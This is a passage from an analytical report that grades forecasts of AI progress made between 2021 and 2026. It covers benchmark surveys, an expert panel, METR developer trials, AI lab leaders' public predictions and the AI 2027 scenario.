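On AI the two groups differed considerably. The institute compared the probabilities they had given to what happened on four questions:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (hard school mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
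| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Progress on the MATH benchmark had already surprised Steinhardt's forecasters by about the time the tournament opened, but both groups in the tournament still gave low odds to the score that AI systems later reached. AI performance at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, surprised them even more.

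A forecaster with perfect foresight would have given a 100% chance to a score at least as high as the actual one on every question. A forecaster whose ranges are merely well judged should give that outcome a chance above 50% about as often as below it, and so average about 50% over many questions. The experts averaged about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

If the four questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would average as low as the experts' 25% about one time in 25, and as low as the superforecasters' 10% about one time in a thousand. But the same advances in language models raised the results on all four. If the four were effectively one question, the odds would be one in four for the experts and one in ten for the superforecasters, and neither result would be remarkable. The true odds are somewhere in between. The evidence that the superforecasters were too cautious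 is fairly good, but the experts' error could more easily have been bad luck.

The small number of questions also weakens the comparison between the groups. The experts were more accurate on all four, but perhaps only because they expected more of technology than the superforecasters did. Their higher expectations made them less accurate on two climate questions. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured about 10,000.

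The climate errors show that specialists can expect more progress than generalists without being more accurate. They are not evidence that the AI experts were merely lucky, because different experts specialise in climate and AI. The forecasts for both climate technologies also fit the pattern in energy forecasting, where people were too optimistic about products that hardly anyone yet sold in quantity.

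The AI specialists were not necessarily insiders, because a person can study the dangers of AI for years without building a model. The result is therefore evidence about experts, broadly defined.

The institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts, as of 2025, and their beliefs about the long-term risks, including extinction. More questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

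### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A later survey produced much better forecasts of test scores. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast AI progress over the following year, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reviewed the results.

About three-quarters of the respondents had some professional or academic experience with AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, about three decades earlier than the median answer in the 2016 survey of AI researchers.

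| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
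| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were almost exact on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. As the survey was getting under way, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on FrontierMath. Respondents who had heard the news needed to foresee a further rise of 17 points on that test, rather than the full 39.

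The reasons people gave for their Cybench forecasts suggest two causes of the error. Some had stressed the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend in its scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest that their models could help criminals. This second group was forecasting what companies would publish as well as what models could do, and a company's own staff should have an advantage in predicting what it will publish.

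Respondents' largest error was on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents underestimated how fast the technology would spread, as forecasters of British renewable energy did, which is the opposite of what Tichy's theory predicts.

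The respondents made the reverse mistake on public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. People who think about AI all day may overestimate how much others think about it.

The forecasters had mixed success predicting changes in the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. They gave a 60% chance to an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and only 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

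Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher scores for the next year than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

The tournament and this survey differ in too many ways to tell why the survey's forecasts were better. The survey's respondents forecast one year ahead instead of up to three, and they had seen ChatGPT. They had also joined through a website that attracts people who expect fast progress, and such people will look well calibrated in a year when progress is fast.

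A group's median forecast can be accurate even if its members are overconfident. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, ran an online quiz that asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI's future. The ranges were too narrow, both among readers who expected too much of AI and among those who expected too little. McKenzie and colleagues had found the same overconfidence among technology professionals. Correcting a forecast for the forecasters' caution is therefore no reason to narrow its margin of error.

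### A standing panel of experts

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has questioned the same people about once a month, whereas most surveys record opinion only once. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts whom policymakers might plausibly consult, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at frontier laboratories and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, each person gives a median and a range.

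In the first three rounds, people in industry, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists made similar forecasts, and the differences between them were rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts did, and the public expected clearly less. For example, the median expert thought AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%.

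This differs from Tichy's surveys, in which top-rated experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities. One possible reason is that test scores for AI models are public, so an economist who follows the news knows most of what an engineer knows. Unpublished results may give a laboratory's staff an advantage of only a few months, which matters little for a forecast to 2030. The industry members may also be unrepresentative of their colleagues, since people who expect AI to transform the world within three years may not want to answer a questionnaire that took the experts a median of 44 minutes a month.

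The forecasts varied far more between individuals than between professions. Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the variation to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of the experts thought that most of the revenue from newly approved American medicines in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter thought less than 10% would.

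### Panel forecasts that events have overtaken

AI has already passed several of the levels the panel expected for 2030. In November and December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

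The section had only about fifteen problems, so 33% meant solving five. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the earlier leading models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. The new model therefore solved only two more than all of them combined. Luck matters on such a short test, especially because the question asked for the best score of any model. But forecasters should have allowed for that by predicting a higher score.

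The panel underestimated progress on FrontierMath by even more. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and one of the panellists, scored his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He gives the best result as 94% by September 2026, while only about 23% of the experts had expected at least 90% by the end of 2030. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

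A third test measures how long a software task AI can handle. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about this in April 2026, the record was an hour and a half. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, while people were still answering, METR gave a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

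The experts' longer-term forecast is hard to reconcile with their shorter-term one. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December would mean doubling about every seven months. At that pace AI would handle eight-hour tasks by the autumn of 2027, but the median expert did not expect this until 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2028. The experts apparently thought progress would soon slow, as the wind power specialists had in 2020 after a period of rapidly falling costs. They may yet be right, since eight-hour tasks could pose new kinds of difficulty.

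These examples may make the panel look more cautious than a full score would, because a forecast for 2030 can already have proved too low but cannot prove too high until 2030. The record on cultured meat has the opposite bias, since the most optimistic dates came due first. The panel's forecasts that have come due underestimated progress by less. Most of the panel expected people to use AI for about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Even if the forecasts on the remaining questions were optimistic, the experts' median for FrontierMath was still years too late.

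Whether a forecast counts as correct can still depend on its wording. In May and June 2026 the median expert and the median superforecaster gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The experts put the chance of a restriction by 2028 at only 25%. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute did not count this order because the models were already out. A company worried about losing access to a model would probably think the event it feared had happened, and earlier than the experts expected.

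### How far the panel changed its mind

In spring 2026 the institute repeated one of its first questions, which asked how important AI would be by 2040. Answers used a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, rising from 7.18 to 7.25.

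The superforecasters closed about half of the gap with the experts in nine months, as one would hope of people who had been too cautious and were paying attention to the evidence. Although the average moved, about three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised their answer by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

By then the superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than the experts for artificial general intelligence. The institute defined this as a system on sale that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question was when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and,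 if it did, expected it in 2050, compared with 2047 for the superforecasters.

Like the published medians in Japan's surveys, these dates assume that the event will happen eventually. If the chance of success is 80%, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of success by 2050 is 40%. The experts thought success was 75% likely by 2065 if it happened at all, which makes the overall chance by then 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

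Nobody can yet score these dates, and the panel's record on tests does not show whether they are right, because a model can pass a mathematics examination long before it can run a company's accounts department. But the experts misjudged the next year of progress on tests, so there is little reason to trust the exact year they name for something much harder to define.

### Mathematicians and FrontierMath

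The FrontierMath result is also evidence of how well people can forecast AI's progress in their own profession. When Epoch AI published the test in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of its problems, which can take a specialist hours or days. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, looked at some of the problems and expected that AI would be unable to solve them for at least several years. The best models solved 40% of the test thirteen months after its publication and 94% within two years.

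Tao gave no score or date, so his remark cannot be graded strictly, and it does not show what mathematicians in general expected. He was an insider in mathematics but not in AI development. He could judge how hard the problems were for people, but that may be a poor guide to when AI will solve them. Some Cybench forecasters had made the same mistake of relying on human difficulty.

People who build AI models did no better on mathematical research. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one of the seven, the problem about the equations that describe fluid flow, in September 2026.

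The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had come closer. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially, by 2040. That forecast would get a respectable Brier score of only 0.16, although the solution came fourteen years before the deadline. When a yes-or-no question has a distant deadline, the score shows little of how far forecasters underestimated the pace of progress. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, and was much further off.

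He blamed part of his error on how test scores rise. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve, climbing slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. A forecaster can allow for this by projecting the trend in the odds, meaning the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. If the odds keep doubling, a score of 2% rises to 4%, then to 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57%. A forecaster who sees only the first two scores and adds two points each time will guess far too low.

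Extrapolating the odds still requires judgement about where to start. FrontierMath scores went from 2% at the start of AI Digest's survey to about 41% a year later. Repeating that growth in the odds for another year gives 96%, close to what happened. But a forecaster who started from o3's 24% would have got 60%. That forecaster might have treated o3 as a one-off jump, which was a reasonable opinion in 2025. Todd recalled similar doubts about whether the faster pace of progress since 2024 would last.

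### Software developers and the speed-up that did not come

Software developers made the opposite error in early 2025, when they expected AI to help them more than it did. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with sixteen experienced developers. Each developer listed real tasks from a large software project they knew well and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each.

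The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it than without it. The 95% range for the increase was 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been slight, but the 24% saving they expected is far outside that range.

Becker and colleagues also asked 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from frontier laboratories, and 34 economists to predict the result. They gave both groups detailed descriptions of the projects and offered to pay them for accuracy. The machine-learning experts predicted a time saving of 38% and the economists 39%, so knowing how AI works gave the experts almost no advantage. People who knew the software projects came closer than either group, but they too expected AI to save time, when in fact the work took longer.

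The developers knew fairly well which tasks would take longer, and their estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

Experience had not corrected the developers' estimates of how much AI helped them, because each developer did each task only once. Jørgensen's developers could find out that an estimate was too low by timing the work, but a developer who finishes a job in two hours with AI never sees how long the same job would have taken without it. The same problem affects other insiders' reports of how much AI already helps them, including reports from staff of AI companies.

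The screen recordings and interviews suggest why the tools disappointed. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They knew the code so well that they often worked faster alone, and the AI lacked much of their unwritten knowledge. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for new projects or unfamiliar code. The mistake resembles Hinton's about radiologists, since in both cases people who had seen what AI could do overlooked the rest of the job.

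Later evidence suggests that the developers may have predicted a real speedup too early. In August 2025, METR began a second trial using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, and the range for the original group runs from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase.

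METR thought the true time saving was probably larger, because the people who expected the most from AI had stayed away. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

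With its experiment in difficulty, METR turned partly to surveys. In one that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR had measured a slowdown in the period covered by the first estimate, although the survey included other kinds of worker and asked about value instead of speed. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that they had its earlier results in mind. If so, they would be the only group in the survey to have learned from a measured error. The forecast for 2027 will be hard to grade without a better measure than the workers' own impressions.

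## Predictions by leaders and staff of AI laboratories, 2021 to 2026

Leaders of AI laboratories seldom answer the surveys given to experts and superforecasters. They forecast in interviews, essays and letters to governments, usually without giving a probability, and they expect far more progress than the people surveyed. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings that superintelligence, AI much more capable than any person, was imminent. But that panel underestimated progress on several tests, so its disagreement with the leaders does not show that the leaders were wrong.

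### Todd's comparison of leaders with other groups

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Experts, superforecasters and the public had given numerical answers to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, while company leaders had mostly made public statements. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that experts had done better but were still too cautious, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He thought people would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to eighteen.

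His clearest case is FrontierMath. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score reached 94% in September 2026, close to his forecast for 2030 and more than three years early. The error on revenue was smaller, since in July OpenAI and Anthropic passed the figure the superforecasters had predicted for the end of 2026.

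Todd's ranking depends heavily on which questions each group answered. The leaders' best-known forecasts were about when AI would do people's work, while the panel's were about test scores and revenue. Most superforecasters asked in March 2025 whether AI would write 90% of all code by September would presumably have correctly said no. Nobody knows what the leaders would have said about FrontierMath. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the difference in subjects, because AI got better at mathematics faster than it took over jobs.

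Forecasters did better on some other questions from the same period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that AI Digest's respondents were mostly right about test scores in 2025. Most forecasters were also right to expect little effect on the economy so far, as Todd acknowledges, so a list with more questions about the economy would have made the surveyed groups look better.

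Whether or not its reasons were good, the most optimistic group also tends to score best when progress is faster than nearly everyone expected, as with the experts on wind power. Todd also had some stake in the result, because critics had said that his own 2025 article on human-level AI repeated company leaders' hype.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of public forecasts, came to nearly the opposite verdict, finding that the forecasts about 2025 it graded had mostly overestimated AI. It attributes this partly to selection, since people who volunteer bold predictions tend to be optimistic. Both verdicts can be true, because people who answer surveys about AI have recently leaned towards caution.

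### A sample of dated predictions

The table below lists public forecasts made from 2021 onwards by frontier laboratories and by people who have led or worked for them. To be included, a forecast had to give a date or a number of years and describe something that people outside the company could check. The last condition rules out dates for "AGI" without a definition and, for example, Mark Zuckerberg's 2025 guess that AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI projects within 12 to 18 months. Many of the entries come from *2025 in AI predictions*, so the table probably overrepresents striking claims.

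| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | | | |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, 2021 | 8% chance that AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | Happened in July 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 2023 | A model that seems like a well-educated person for an hour "could" be two or three years away | August 2026 | Broadly right |
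| Elon Musk, xAI, 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Aidan McLaughlin, at OpenAI in 2025, 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium Prize Problem | End of 2025 | Wrong; AI solved one in September 2026 |
| Musk, 2025 | xAI releases its Grok 5 model | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic, 2025 | Models can work alone for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Right if they need to succeed half the time, wrong at 80% |
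| OpenAI, 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, and of more significant ones from 2028 | 2026 and 2028 | Too cautious |
| Musk, 2025 | AI "smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026 | Open; not met so far |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI", matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Open |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic, 2025 | Models able to automate any white-collar job, "near guaranteed" | 2028 | Open |
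| **Effects on work** | | | |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents "may" join the workforce and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Mostly wrong |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code, and "may" write essentially all of it six months later | September 2025, March 2026 | Wrong for software in general |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | May 2030 | Open |
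| Amodei, January 2026 | Models "might" do most or all of a software engineer's work in 6 to 12 months | January 2027 | Open |

Nine of the forecasts have come due. Five were too optimistic, two were too cautious, and two were about right on a lenient reading. This roughly agrees with Todd. Eight of the nine were forecasts that something would or could happen, and three of those came true on time. For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor, has graded 69 of its own forecasts, mostly for the year ahead, and counts 48% as fully correct. Eight cases are too few to show that laboratory insiders do worse.

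### Forecasts of what AI can do

The two predictions that proved too cautious both involved mathematics or discovery. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026, based on what its own research progress appeared to indicate. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved the Millennium Prize Problem about fluid flow and hundreds of other open problems. OpenAI had therefore placed significant discoveries at least a year too late, even though it could see its own unpublished results.

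McLaughlin was about nine months too early on the Millennium Prize Problem, which was closer than the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024, who were about 28 years too late. A Brier score would not reflect this difference. His 60% forecast receives a penalty of 0.36, while a sceptic who gave a 2% chance for 2025 receives almost none, even if the sceptic did not expect a solution before 2050.

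Scorecards of famous predictions can also mislead in other ways. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its twelve forecasts by August and counted only one as correct, the Olympiad gold medal. It credits that forecast to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet against Christiano. But Yudkowsky had only put the chance at 16% or more. He was less wrong than Christiano, but neither clearly expected the medal. The site also says it logs the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

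The best-known forecasts are of AGI, and they are the hardest to grade. Altman expects AGI before the American president's term ends in January 2029. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives it a 50% chance by 2028. That is close to the date he gave in 2011, so he has not pushed his forecast back as I. J. Good did. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether AI can invent a theory such as relativity from what Einstein knew, instead of only proving other people's conjectures. In 2025 he said this was three to five years away. The proofs of 2026 do not meet his test because they answered questions that people had posed.

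Anthropic's definition of powerful AI is more detailed. Besides matching Nobel Prize winners, the system must use any interface available to a person doing digital work, reason by itself through tasks that last hours, days or weeks, and interact with the physical world. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says Anthropic is apparently the only AI company with an official date, and expresses doubt that the date is right. AI has probably reached the required level in mathematics. Reaching it in most disciplines by early 2027, along with the other abilities, would take a great deal of progress in a few months.

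### Who writes the code

People have checked Amodei's forecast about code more than any other. He told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. The next day Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, disagreed, saying he expected the share to be "more like 20-30%" (Fortune, 2025). Krishna gave no deadline, and IBM also had an interest in the answer because it sells the work of many programmers.

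In October 2025, when the Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff asked about the forecast, Amodei replied that it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* points out that this claim was narrower than the one he made in March, which was about programming in general. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* tested the narrower claim and doubted that even it was true. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson put the share of code written by AI across the company at 70–90%.

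Later assessments were more favourable. *Claim Chowder* (2026), from the technology blog Daring Fireball, returned to Amodei's prediction after a year. Its writer had saved the prediction expecting to laugh at it, but by March 2026 he thought Amodei had been wrong only because his remarks were too simple. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the prediction was probably off by a matter of months there, which fits Todd's rule of six to eighteen months. It is much less clear whether the same is true of banks, governments and hospitals.

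The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. *2025 in AI predictions* did not count lines, because a simple script can produce any number of them. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest on design, testing and meetings. If AI does 90% of the writing and needs no supervision, the same work takes 64% as long, which makes the engineer about 1.6 times as productive. People who hear "90% of the code" may imagine a productivity gain closer to tenfold.

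Altman's forecast about agents had a similar problem. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review of a scenario published in April 2025, found that general assistants, which book trips or order food, struggled to attract users that year. Coding agents did much better, and by September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year. Agents had therefore begun to change the output of software companies, but hardly that of companies in general. The forecast about entry-level jobs runs to 2030. There has been no large effect on total employment so far, but a fall in employment among new graduates could be too small to show up in the total.

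### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI until the spring of 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He extrapolated from trends, estimating that each year companies would use about three times as much computing power to train their best models, and that better algorithms would make that power about three times as effective. Together these would multiply effective computing power by about ten a year, before counting gains from new ways of using the models.

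Delisle (2025) checked the essay's numbers against public data a year later and found that they mostly held up, though he warned that such estimates are noisy. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (May 2026) counted eight correct predictions about technology and infrastructure and eight false ones about politics. The correct ones included the shortage of electricity for data centres and the growing use of test-time compute (letting a model work for longer on each answer). The false ones included a voluntary merger of the laboratories and trillions of dollars from Congress.

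This fits an insider who knew AI better than he knew Washington. However, Dubach chose which claims to count, and some of his verdicts on politics may be premature, because Aschenbrenner expected the merger and the public money to come with an American government AGI project that would start in 2027 or 2028. Readers of *How did Leo do?* (2026), an evaluation that used Anthropic's Claude to check the essay, also disagreed about his forecast of an arms race with China. One thought that China's heavy reliance on copying American models counted against it, while another thought that Chinese companies had become much more competitive. A third reader, who keeps a separate scorecard, marked as wrong Aschenbrenner's technical forecast that freely downloadable models would fall far behind, since the Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the best.

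The central forecast, AGI by 2027, has a year to run.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote his first scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, when he did not work for an AI company. Scott Alexander, who worked with him on the sequel, judged in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the scenario could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. This is an impression, not an item-by-item score, but it is still a good result for an outsider. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he published the scenario, and he left in 2024.

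In April 2025 his organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company builds an AI that can replace its best programmers by March 2027, and superintelligence follows within the year. The team has graded it twice by estimating the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. A pace of 1 means events happen on schedule. At 0.75, an event due a year after publication happens after sixteen months.

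In February 2026 the team estimated that AI was progressing at about 0.65 times the scenario's pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with 85% in the scenario. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company did in the scenario. That company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real race was much closer. By August 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the pace was 0.7 to 0.9 times the scenario's. The team still counted clear misses, including that China had not merged its AI projects, the laboratories' security was weaker than the scenario assumed, and a poll showed no rise in public concern.

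These figures are approximate. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 0.75, but the team preferred categories because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. In August it dropped some older predictions, including those about mid-2025 test scores, so part of the improvement may come from the change in the list. The forecasters also graded their own predictions, although they published the result for each one.

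A pace below 1 was to be expected because the scenario described the course the team thought most likely, not their median forecast. When an event could come soon or be delayed by decades, its median date is later than its most likely date. In April 2025 the team's rough median for the programming milestone was 2028, or 33 to 44 months away, compared with 23 months in the scenario. If that median had been right, the pace would have been about 0.5 to 0.7. The first grade fits that range, and the second suggests that the median was slightly too late.

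The members of the team disagree about when AI will automate all coding. In February 2026 Kokotajlo, a former laboratory employee, expected it in 2029, while Eli Lifland, a superforecaster who has not worked for a laboratory, expected it in the early 2030s. It will be some years before anyone can say who was right.

### Forecasts of revenue

Insiders' forecasts of revenue have more often been too low. In October 2025 Anthropic was aiming for annualised revenue of $20 billion to $26 billion by the end of 2026. Todd puts the actual figure at about $65 billion in September. A target may be lower than a forecast, because a company would rather beat the figure it gives investors than miss it. But Anthropic had good reason to forecast accurately, because it would have needed to order far more computing power if it expected $65 billion than if it expected $26 billion.

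*AI 2027* also forecast too little revenue. It predicted that the leading company would have annualized revenue of $18 billion at the end of 2025 and $38 billion in September 2026. OpenAI's was about $20 billion at the end of 2025.

Aschenbrenner made the opposite error when he thought it plausible that a single large technology company would earn $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. In March 2026, *How did Leo do?* put the best figure at $60 billion and called revenue his clearest miss. The forecast was not yet due, and within four months OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion. He still seems to have been wrong about a single company, but by much less than it appeared in March.

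### What insiders know that outsiders do not

A laboratory's staff can use models months before the public can, and they know how much computing power the company has ordered. Outsiders have to guess at both. When the AI Futures Project graded its forecast for the largest training run, its best guess was that no run had been much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It said its uncertainty was "extremely wide" because companies disclose so little, though a few hundred of their employees could have answered the question immediately.

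Inside knowledge may have helped Aschenbrenner make his forecast about test-time compute. OpenAI released o1, its first model built around the idea, three months after he published the essay and about five months after he left the company. He may have known of the work, although outsiders had also written about the approach by then.

The advantage of inside information is harder to find in longer forecasts. Despite its private results, OpenAI did not expect what AI would do in mathematics in 2026, and Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 scenario without any private results. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, people in industry gave much the same forecasts as everyone else.

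Some of what insiders know may also be wrong. In Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, the average estimate of how much AI speeds up their programming rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in the seven months to April 2026. METR's second trial, with developers outside the company and older tools, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considered too low. But the AI Futures Project thought that Anthropic's employees probably overestimated the effect, and Kokotajlo settled on 2 times. Company leaders who rely on such surveys to forecast the automation of software engineering may be sincere but too optimistic.

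### What could bend their statements

Critics usually suspect that financial interest biases these forecasts. A reader who replied to Todd's 2025 article, *The case for AGI by 2030*, wrote of company heads that "it's their job to overhype", and compared them with the heads of cryptocurrency and tobacco companies. *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an anonymous scorecard by Intelligibberish, calls their forecasts marketing. The sums are large enough to matter. OpenAI's valuation rose by $200 billion in the six months after April 2025, and many employees own shares.

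A motive to exaggerate does not prove that insiders did so, however, and some of the evidence points the other way. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own laboratory, also depends on investors, yet in 2025 he said that AI able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away. Kokotajlo was ready to give up his OpenAI shares to criticise the company, and he continued to forecast early dates. As with the British experts of the 1990s, it is hard to distinguish people who exaggerate from people who believe what they say.

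There is firmer evidence that policy aims can affect the wording of forecasts. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic cited the essay in its advice to the White House on AI policy, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The submission stated as an expectation what the essay had called a possibility, and it left out the warning about delay. Anthropic was asking for tighter export controls and more government testing of models, both of which seem more urgent if the date is close. Amodei may have become more confident in those five months, but the submission attributed the date to his essay.

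Hiring probably affects these predictions in two ways. A company that promises to build powerful AI soon can recruit people who want to take part, although there is little direct evidence that leaders choose dates for that purpose. Its recruits are also more likely to have believed in early dates before they arrived, as Kokotajlo did. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the company selected them partly for their opinions.

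People who have left, or who never speak in public, may think differently. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who no longer works there, said in 2025 that AGI felt about a decade away. Kokotajlo could say little in public about the future of AI while he was at OpenAI, so he published the sequel to his first scenario only after he left.

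## How much weight to give a laboratory's prediction

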